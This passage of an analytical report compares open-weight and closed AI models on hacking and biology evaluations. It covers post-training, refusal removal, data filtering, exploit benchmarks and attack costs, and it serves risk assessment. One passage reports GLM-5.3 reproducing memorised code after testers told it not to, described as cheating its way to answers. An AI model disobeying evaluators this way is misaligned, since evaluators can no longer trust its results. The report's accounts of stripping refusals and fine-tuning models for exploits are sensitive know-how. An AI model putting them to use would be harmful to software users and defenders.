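The lags measured so far are for models as their developers released them. Most of those developers wanted a good programmer or all-round assistant, and few set out to build a skilled hacker or virologist. Anyone who wants those abilities can train an open-weight model further. If that works, a lag measured at release overstates how long an ability stays out of reach. Further training has so far worked much better for hacking skill than for rare knowledge, and nearly all the evidence comes from models far too large for a home computer.

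### Practice without a new base model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model, which is the product of initial training on text, and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 therefore has the same 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2 and started with the same factual knowledge. Comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment on what further training alone can add, although Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used.

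Much of that practice was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the same training recipe as for GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Many of the tasks resembled long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a program was running slowly, speed it up, and prove that the output was still as good. Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces by hand, so they used AI agents. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Its judgments counted only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

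Z.ai also deliberately trained its model to hack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. Yet Z.ai calls the resulting ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. Both can be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it learned to write exploits as a side effect, which is how *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains it. In that case, a developer who only wants a model that reviews code well may end up publishing one that can also attack it.

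Z.ai's own scores for the two models, with the best closed model in its comparison, were:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | known flaws found and triggered (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| DeepSWE | programming tasks with a six-hour limit | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| ExploitBench | average progress towards a working exploit (41 flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
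| ExploitGym, 2 hours | exploits completed (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | exploits completed (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Two months of extra training closed the whole gap in finding known flaws and almost four-fifths of the gap in programming. It closed a little over half of the gap on ExploitBench and between a third and two-fifths of the gap on ExploitGym, which counts only finished exploits. GLM-5.3 made its largest proportional improvement at the hardest stage of an attack, but it still trails most there.

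GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little because it is only about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could be due to chance. The test also uses flaws that are already known. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release, notes that when CyberGym's makers looked for new flaws, they had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine.

The ExploitGym scores depend on how fast each model generates text, because Z.ai set the time limit using each model's typical speed on commercial services. It assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploits in two hours, while Kimi K3 completed 36 in two hours and 70 in six. Kimi K3 can generate about 860,000 tokens in six hours, roughly as many as GLM-5.3 generates in two (830,000). When the models generate similar amounts of text, the gap is still large at 35 exploits, but it is about half the two-hour gap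 of 69.

The knowledge scores are much less impressive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 34% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, well below other top models. Without a matching score for GLM-5.2, that figure can't show whether the extra training added any facts. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, GLM-5.3 scored 91.7%, against the 91.4% CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, but strong models all score near the top of that test. GLM-5.3 did gain about eight points on a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but that version allows tools, and better tool use could explain the gain without any new knowledge.

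### What outside testers confirmed

Z.ai had an interest in high scores for GLM-5.3, but Anthropic, a competitor, tested the model independently. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on ExploitBench's flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts are independent, then more than half the time two equally good models would differ by at least that much.

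These results also show that Z.ai's ExploitBench score is generous. The score counts partial progress and combines what the model achieved across three revisions of each task, so a model can score 54% while finishing an exploit in only 12% of attempts.

On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in four of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Four successes are few, but they are consistent with the other results. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, and in one session it found several in a browser component and combined them into a working exploit. This is better evidence of real skill than a benchmark built on known flaws. When the researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, it built a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.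 The Flash version is still large, with 320 billion parameters, and its weights would fill more than five RTX 5090 cards.

Anthropic sells closed models and has argued that the release of GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so it had a reason to stress the model's strength. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, puts the model further from the frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading US systems.

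The lag was also four months before Z.ai's extra training. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.3 improved a great deal in two months, but so did the closed models. Deliberate training seems to have kept the lag from growing but has not shortened it. Even so, an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level on complete exploits for Chrome in just under five months.

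Long operations remain a weak point. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Irregular counted a scenario as completed after a single success, so GLM-5.3 may not be reliable on those three.

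Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, when the model searched open-source software for flaws, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this. In another test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that these violations occurred in a separate evaluation from the multi-stage attacks, so they don't cast doubt on the three completed scenarios.

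Z.ai's method could help a small model less because the model can store less. At 2 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 can store up to about 190 gigabytes, and a 20-billion-parameter model only 5. If part of GLM-5.3's gain came from learning to use code that its base model had already memorised, the same training would do less for a model that had memorised little code. This is plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that models hold many facts they fail to recall. Nobody has tested it by giving a small model GLM-5.3's training.

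### Why similar training achieved little in 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI tried to train an open-weight model for hacking, with almost no improvement. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it wanted to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with the model. The imagined attacker had skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI applied its own best reinforcement-learning methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

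For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On five simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, succeeded without hints. OpenAI then tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. The model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code offline, but hardly inside a live network.

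OpenAI examined the failures and found that few had to do with security. gpt-oss managed its time badly, misread the limits of its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. It had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks in general, so training on more puzzles did little to fix these problems.

This diagnosis may explain why GLM-5.3 did so much better. Z.ai trained it on a broad range of long tasks, which a model fails if it manages time poorly or gives up too soon, and its hacking improved along with its programming. OpenAI listed the small size and narrow range of its training material among its study's limits, and noted that the material included no previously unknown flaws in real software. If so, general persistence is most of what an open model lacks for long operations, and a developer can supply it with enough varied practice.

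However, GLM-5.3 also has about six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and started from a stronger model. Perhaps only large models benefit this much. GLM-5.3 also took different tests, some of which allow partial credit. The 2025 result no longer shows what post-training can do for large open-weight models, but it may still describe the difficulty with smaller ones.

### The suggestion that Kimi K3 learned from filtered answers

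Kimi K3 matched or beat closed models on several general tests but was poor at writing exploits. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading US models. It did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws, while the US models did so on 20. Was this a limit of the model, or only a gap in its training?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but very few exploits. A model trained on them would match the original on ordinary tests but fall behind on exploits, as Kimi K3 did. CAISI calls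 its results preliminary and says it tested the US models with their filters off, so their scores include abilities that nobody could have copied through the public service.

The suggestion is The Decoder's own and rests on an accusation that has not been proved. Several results fit it poorly:

- Claude models also refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, so a model that had learned mostly from Claude should be weak there too. Yet Kimi K3 came within five points of GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's pathogen test. It could have learned the pathogen facts from published papers, though, while few texts show someone building an exploit step by step.
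- In Z.ai's comparison Kimi K3 scored 80.0% on CyberGym, less than four points below the best closed model. Filters would have to block exploit writing much more strictly than flaw finding to produce such a contrast.
- Unfiltered answers did not help gpt-oss much. One of the methods OpenAI tried was to train it on successful attempts at security puzzles by an internal forerunner of o3. This was distillation from a stronger model with nothing held back, and the gain was still at most four points.

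A simpler explanation is that a model needs a lot of deliberate practice to write exploits, and Moonshot AI did not provide that practice. The results for GLM-5.2 support this. It scored even lower than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, then gained 30 points as GLM-5.3 after Z.ai trained it further. The same filters kept Z.ai from getting exploits out of the closed models, so the gain probably did not come from copying their public answers. Under either explanation, the weakness came from the training and a developer can remove it.

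They differ in what closed companies can do to slow the spread. If developers of open-weight models depended on distillation, filters on a closed model would also delay the abilities of other companies' models, an extra benefit of frontier-only safeguards. Judging by GLM-5.3, any such delay lasts only until another developer builds its own practice environments, which in this case happened weeks after Kimi K3 appeared.

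### Training gpt-oss for biology

OpenAI's worst-case study is also the most direct test of whether later training can supply missing biology knowledge. The company made a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, trained it on biology questions and taught it to use a web browser better. Because the model trailed human experts most at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI created extra training examples for that skill by using o3 to insert mistakes into existing protocols.

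The trained model was strong on written questions. On one set of long-form questions, the released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the trained model scored above the expert level. At finding errors in protocols, the trained model stayed below the expert mark of 54% despite the extra examples. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the rest. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help. The model card reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's High level in either biology or hacking.

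The results on SecureBio's tests are somewhat more worrying. Averaged over the four tests, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier, and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Whether the model stayed behind o3 therefore depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI also acknowledges that the worst case for other open-weight models could be closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest, because it gave those models no special training.

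OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to ending refusals and giving the model a browser. Neither adds knowledge to the model itself, because ending refusals only lets it share what it already knew, and the browser lets it look up information it lacks. This is consistent with the view that a model's knowledge depends on its size and initial training text, and that later training adds little.

OpenAI removed hazardous biology documents from gpt-oss's pretraining data. It notes that an attacker might gain more by training the model on such documents than by reinforcement learning, but it did not test this. The study therefore tests how far reinforcement learning can make up for missing knowledge, and leaves open how much knowledge an attacker could add.

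### Leaving biology out of the initial training text

Later training can bring out little about a subject that was missing from a model's original training text, so a developer can widen the gap on purpose by limiting that text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous documents and cut several general biology collections to about half their size.

OpenAI checked the effect of the second step by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that had similar scores on general tests but was trained without halving the biology text. It trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two scored about the same. OpenAI concluded that halving the biology text had little effect, and that an attacker might also gain little by adding biology text back.

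Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references predicts roughly this result. In their data, ten times as much literature on a topic added about 0.08 to a model's quality score. On that slope, halving the literature costs:

0.08 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.02

A loss of two points out of a hundred would be hard to detect on tests whose margins of error are several points wide. The formula implies that a developer must remove nearly all the text on a subject to make much difference, and that the comparison with o4-mini is not evidence that complete removal would be ineffective. For the same reason, the comparison does little to rule out a large gain for an attacker who restores text that is missing altogether.

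O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that thoroughly filtering dangerous material out of the initial training text gives open-weight models a safeguard that resists tampering. The argument is sound in principle. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a little further training can undo the refusal, whereas a model that never learned the material has to be taught it. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on repetition suggest that an attacker would need the missing documents, many restatements of them and the computing power to train on them all.

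Filtering training data can delay the spread of dangerous knowledge only so much, because a model with a browser or a private library can still read the missing material. Filtering also protects only the models whose developers choose it, so someone who wants biology help can download a different one. It could still be valuable in small models, since they have the least spare capacity for relearning and are the hardest to monitor.

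### A small model trained for one field

Specializing a small model in one field might make up for its size. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues at IBM (2026) test this in cybersecurity with CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, all small enough for a home graphics card. The models are meant to help defenders read threat reports and investigate incidents.

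The team started with about 400,000 security questions and answers that it had built earlier from public sources. Experts designed the steps that a good answer to each kind of question should follow. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then searched for supporting documents and rewrote the answers accordingly. The team trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten answers. This is also a form of distillation, since the models learned from answers written by a model six times the size of the largest of them.

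On a test of matching reported software flaws to the underlying type of weakness, the 20-billion-parameter version ranked first and the 4-billion-parameter version second, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's specialised Sec-Gemini v1. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the IBM models trailed only Sec-Gemini v1. Across a wider set of tests, the extra training improved on the starting models by 7% to 14% on average. Levi and colleagues also describe earlier work in which an 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini after further training on security text.

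So a small model can outperform much larger ones on knowledge of a single field. But the larger models were at least a year old when the work appeared in 2026, so the result doesn't show how a small model would compare with current frontier models. CyberPal's good results may also partly reflect the similarity between its training material and the test questions. The training material draws on a public graph of links between attack methods, weaknesses and other security entries, and the test on which CyberPal did best requires identifying links of the same kind.

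The two question sets in the frontier comparison leave out most of what makes hacking dangerous. The models did not have to find a flaw in unfamiliar code, write an exploit, carry out an attack over many steps, or notice and repair their own mistakes. No training example was longer than 8,192 tokens, while a long attack can take millions. Z.ai therefore showed with GLM-5.3 that practice can add long-horizon skill to a very large model, while IBM showed with CyberPal that focused lessons can add textbook knowledge to a small one.

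The IBM result probably carries over only in part to expert biology. Catalogues of software weaknesses are public, well organized and repeated in many places, so they are easy to turn into hundreds of thousands of training examples. The same approach might well work for the standard laboratory methods in textbooks. But only a handful of specialists have the knowledge that World Class Biology tests, so a developer would first have to find enough text about it or persuade the specialists to write it down.

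## How leading open-weight models perform in hacking tests

IBM tested CyberPal only on questions about security, but government institutes and security companies have tested the leading open-weight models on actual hacking tasks, from a single flaw to a whole simulated network. In mid-2026 the best of these models trailed closed ones by four to five months on short tasks and by about seven months on whole attacks, though the seven-month figure is based on far fewer tests. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appear in most of the tests, all need a server to run.

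### Short tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) is the widest comparison. AISI gave each model 70 tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). Eighteen tasks suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

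GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been 6 to 10 months.

Each model made five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 in total, so chance alone can shift its average by two or three points. The match at expert level depends on only eight tasks. The pairings still seem reliable, because the open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task.

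CAISI's results from late 2025 support the longer lag for that year. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, on two sets of hacking tasks. The model solved 40.0% of Cybench and 50.5% of CVE-Bench. Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, solved 46.9% and 66.7%, so the lag was more than five months. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4 by five points on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. At least for this model, hacking skill arrived later than scientific knowledge.

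AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. CAISI compared those two with open-weight models on CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 39.3%. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, would solve about 32%, based on only some of the puzzles.

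Converting these percentages to odds allows a comparison with biology. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about five times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, compared with about 1.8 times on World Class Biology and 2.2 times on GPQA Diamond. The larger advantage in hacking doesn't have to mean a longer lag, because hacking scores have also been rising fast, so a large gap can amount to only a few months of progress.

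By November, open-weight models led on at least one hacking test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security built web applications with 14 planted flaws each, which no model could have seen in training, and ran seven models in its own four-agent attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 12 and was the only model to find all of them at least once over its three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model in the test, also averaged 12.

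A margin of one flaw in 14 is small. A Security also gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up, so the models didn't have to work out where to look. It tested no Anthropic model, and if it used the public versions of the others, their filters may have blocked some of the work. Still, the result shows that, inside a good harness and on web applications of moderate size, the choice between an open-weight and a closed model no longer mattered much.

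### Writing exploits

Anthropic later explained that when it released its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model. Within about a month, academic researchers had produced two tests that were hard enough. Z.ai later tested GLM-5.3 on one of them, ExploitGym. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the other, *ExploitBench* (2026).

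ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each one, the model receives a copy of V8 that contains the flaw, along with the repair that later removed it. Because the flaw is already known, the model only has to turn it into as much control as possible. Progress is measured by milestones. The lowest involve reaching the flawed code and making the program crash. Higher ones involve reading and changing memory that should be off limits, then diverting the program from its normal course. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The grader runs each exploit several times with the program's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that depends on one particular arrangement fails.

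CAISI counts 16 milestones per flaw and reports the share that a model reaches across all 41 flaws. In its report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, or about three and a half milestones per flaw compared with nine. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, followed two weeks later, and The Decoder gives its scores to one decimal place.

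| Model | CAISI, 8 July | UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | not listed |
| Leading US models, average | not listed | 76.2% |

GLM-5.2 gained only three points between the two columns, but the average for the leading US models in the later column is 19 points above the best single model in the earlier one. A larger budget in the joint assessment could explain the jump. CAISI's July report limited each model to 300 messages per task, and a model still making progress at that point gains more from extra time than one that is stuck. The joint assessment doesn't name the US models or give its budget, so this is a guess. It is safer to compare scores only within a column.

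The open-weight models are far behind in both columns, and the gap is even wider for full exploits. Kimi K3 completed none for the 41 flaws, while the leading closed US models averaged 20. Kimi K3 may still be able to write a full exploit, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would score zero about one time in eight. But its result rules out a rate close to that of the closed models. This gap is less visible in the partial scores, because Kimi K3 earned about a third of the available credit without completing any exploits.

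Refusals don't explain the low scores. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked, and the joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. Hosting faults are also unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's scores, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers, in the 8-bit version that Z.ai appears to serve, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks.

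CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Claude Opus 4.6 overall, which agrees with AISI's result for short tasks. The lag for finished exploits could not be measured in July because Kimi K3 had not finished any. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, just under five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and it finished almost as many exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that put GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits at more than twice its predecessor's. This independently supports the size of the improvement in Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which rose by a factor of 2.2.

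Attackers, like the models in these tests, often have the fix for a vulnerability. The developers of an open-source browser publish a fix in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. The model produced working exploits for six releases, each requiring a single click from the victim and costing roughly $1,000. This is stronger evidence of practical skill than any ExploitBench score because the target was the real browser, and the model is one that anyone can download.

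### Whole attacks

AISI's range "The Last Ones" requires a model to use many skills in sequence to complete 32 steps across four sections of a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI runs each model ten times and averages how far it gets.

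GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months before it that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on whole attacks, compared with five months on short tasks. However, AISI's headline figure for both models is 4 to 7 months.

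AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them, though it found broadly similar results on the other ranges. The extra lag is also plausible because closed models may be improving fastest on long attacks, which would leave open-weight models furthest behind there. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on hacking puzzles in April but significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

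Within the token limit, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

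Kimi K3's single completion gives a short lag, measured by time to a first success. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, completed the range, and Kimi K3's weights came out 111 days later. Unless an earlier closed model had also completed it, the lag was under four months. But Kimi K3 was still far from equal reliability, which would have required six completions in ten attempts. Completions are also too rare to rank models finely. GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of its ten attempts, only two more than Kimi K3. Two models that each had a 20% chance of completing the attack would differ by at least two completions in about four out of ten such comparisons. The average step reached separates the models better.

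The lag before an open-weight model's first success is longer on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Its scenarios draw on real incidents, and the model must choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when an approach fails. According to Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Pogorelec traces the progress of closed models on the test back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The weights of Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to solve a scenario, were released in late July 2026, more than seven months after GPT-5.2. GLM-5.3 later scored three out of 13. Among closed models, GPT-6 Astra scored nine out of ten, and Qazinform reports a higher score of 12 out of 12 in another assessment.

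Irregular has a harder test suite, FrontierCyber, which requires open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both made relevant progress on it, but neither proved a security failure or had a verified success.

### Missing skill or weak persistence

AISI says its data can't show why a model stalls partway through the range. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a plan over a long session.

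What an attacker could do with an inferior model depends partly on why the model fails. If the failures are mostly bad luck, more runs will overcome them. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has a 90% chance of completing it at least once in 22 independent runs. If the model lacks a necessary skill, every run will fail at the same point. Even when more runs would help, a defended network may not allow an attacker 22 of them.

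Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on bounded tasks, three of which it solved. It solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, on which those closed models did better. Irregular therefore thinks GLM-5.2's main problem is persistence in carrying out long chains of dependent steps, rather than technique. AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and behind it on the range.

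The average steps on "The Last Ones" allow a rough check. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success p and that a failure ends the run, the simplest version of the compounding-error argument. Then:

average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

Kimi K3's average of 17 implies a p of about 95.8%, which predicts that the model would complete the attack in one run out of four. It completed one out of ten. The US models' average of 28.5 implies a p of about 99.3%, which predicts completion in 80% of runs, but they completed 60% to 70%. Both shortfalls would be expected if the later steps were harder than the earlier ones, but they are also small enough to be due to chance. A model with a true completion rate of 25% would complete one run or none in about a quarter of ten-run tests.

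On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled. If it were equally error-prone at every step, it would have fallen behind from the start. Either the steps after 11 need something that GLM-5.2 can't do, or the model works worse as a session gets longer. Starting it at step 12 in a fresh session, with the earlier work already done, would help show which explanation is right, but AISI doesn't report such a test.

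A lack of persistence probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' weak hacking results. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering projects, behind only Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. A model that does this well on large programming projects is presumably persistent, yet GLM-5.3 solved fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, while the best closed models solved nearly all of theirs. Part of the gap therefore seems specific to hacking. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ranking covers one configuration on one leaderboard.

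Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads AISI's results differently in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thinks open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. If so, the gap should be widest on tasks unlike anything in the training data. The longer lag that researchers have found on private benchmarks fits his view, as does a model stalling partway through an unfamiliar network. However, Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, and AISI's data don't show whether the open-weight models fall short in generalisation, persistence or skill.

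Missing skill and weak persistence probably both contribute, to different degrees in different models. Kimi K3 recovered from setbacks better than GLM-5.2 but finished no exploits, so its most obvious weakness in July was a missing skill. Open-weight models may not have that weakness for long, given how much practice improved GLM-5.3 in two months.

### What a run costs

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper to run, which partly offsets their lower reliability for an attacker. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices. A Security calculated the cost per confirmed flaw for each of its models.

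| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| One confirmed flaw (A Security) | GPT-5.6 Sol: $31.85 | GLM-5.3: $10.49 |
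| | Gemini 3.8 Flash: $9.54 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.81 |

For the price of one Opus 4.5 run on a cyber range, an attacker could buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra runs help only if some get further than the average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was below that of a model seven months older. The costs for short tasks come from tasks that both models solved every time. Those tasks were presumably among the easiest, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of a hard task.

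GLM-5.3 also cost slightly more per flaw than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so open-weight models aren't always cheaper. The cost figures are approximate. AISI used outside hosting companies, whose charges may differ from the advertised ones. A Security left out several parts of a full scan, such as the search for leads, and priced GLM-5.3 at Z.ai's official rates but used recorded spending for the other models.

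Even the highest of these costs is small compared with what a successful attack can earn or destroy. Most criminal groups could afford a working Firefox exploit at Lee's figure of $1,000. Reliability and skill are therefore more likely than money to limit how much someone could do with these models.

### Test conditions

The institutes tried to measure the most that each model could do, so they switched off the closed US models' filters. That was the right choice for measuring a lag, because people who download an open-weight model face no such filters. Members of the public use the closed models with filters on, so those who compare the two kinds of model will often find the open-weight one closer than in these tests, or even ahead, because it refuses less.

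AISI didn't tune its set-up to individual open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Harness comparisons by Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that the underestimate could be larger for some models, since detailed instructions more than doubled the number of confirmed flaws that GLM-5.1 found. CAISI also used a standard, simple agent. A determined attacker or a security company would tune the set-up to one model, so the lags measured by the institutes may be somewhat longer than the lags in practice.

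Token limits can also make tests underestimate a model's ability. All results on "The Last Ones" come from runs of at most 100 million tokens, and an attacker could pay for more. Whether more tokens would help depends on why the models stall.

Kimi K3's assessment is based on the least evidence. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how they had to host the model, and CAISI's estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, which covers 41 flaws in one program. CAISI gives that estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. Irregular judged Kimi K3 strong on bounded tasks, including browser exploitation, which is a reason to think ExploitBench alone understates its ability.

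The ranges, by contrast, overstate how far any of these models would get against a well-protected company, because the ranges have no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers deliberately left open. This affects the absolute scores more than the lags between closed and open-weight models, because both are tested under the same easy conditions.

### Four months or seven for GLM-5.3

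CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in these tests, was about four months behind the leading US systems, The Straits Times reported. Using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Barry's estimate would mean that hacking ability takes two or three months longer than general ability to reach open-weight models, while CAISI's would mean it takes no longer.

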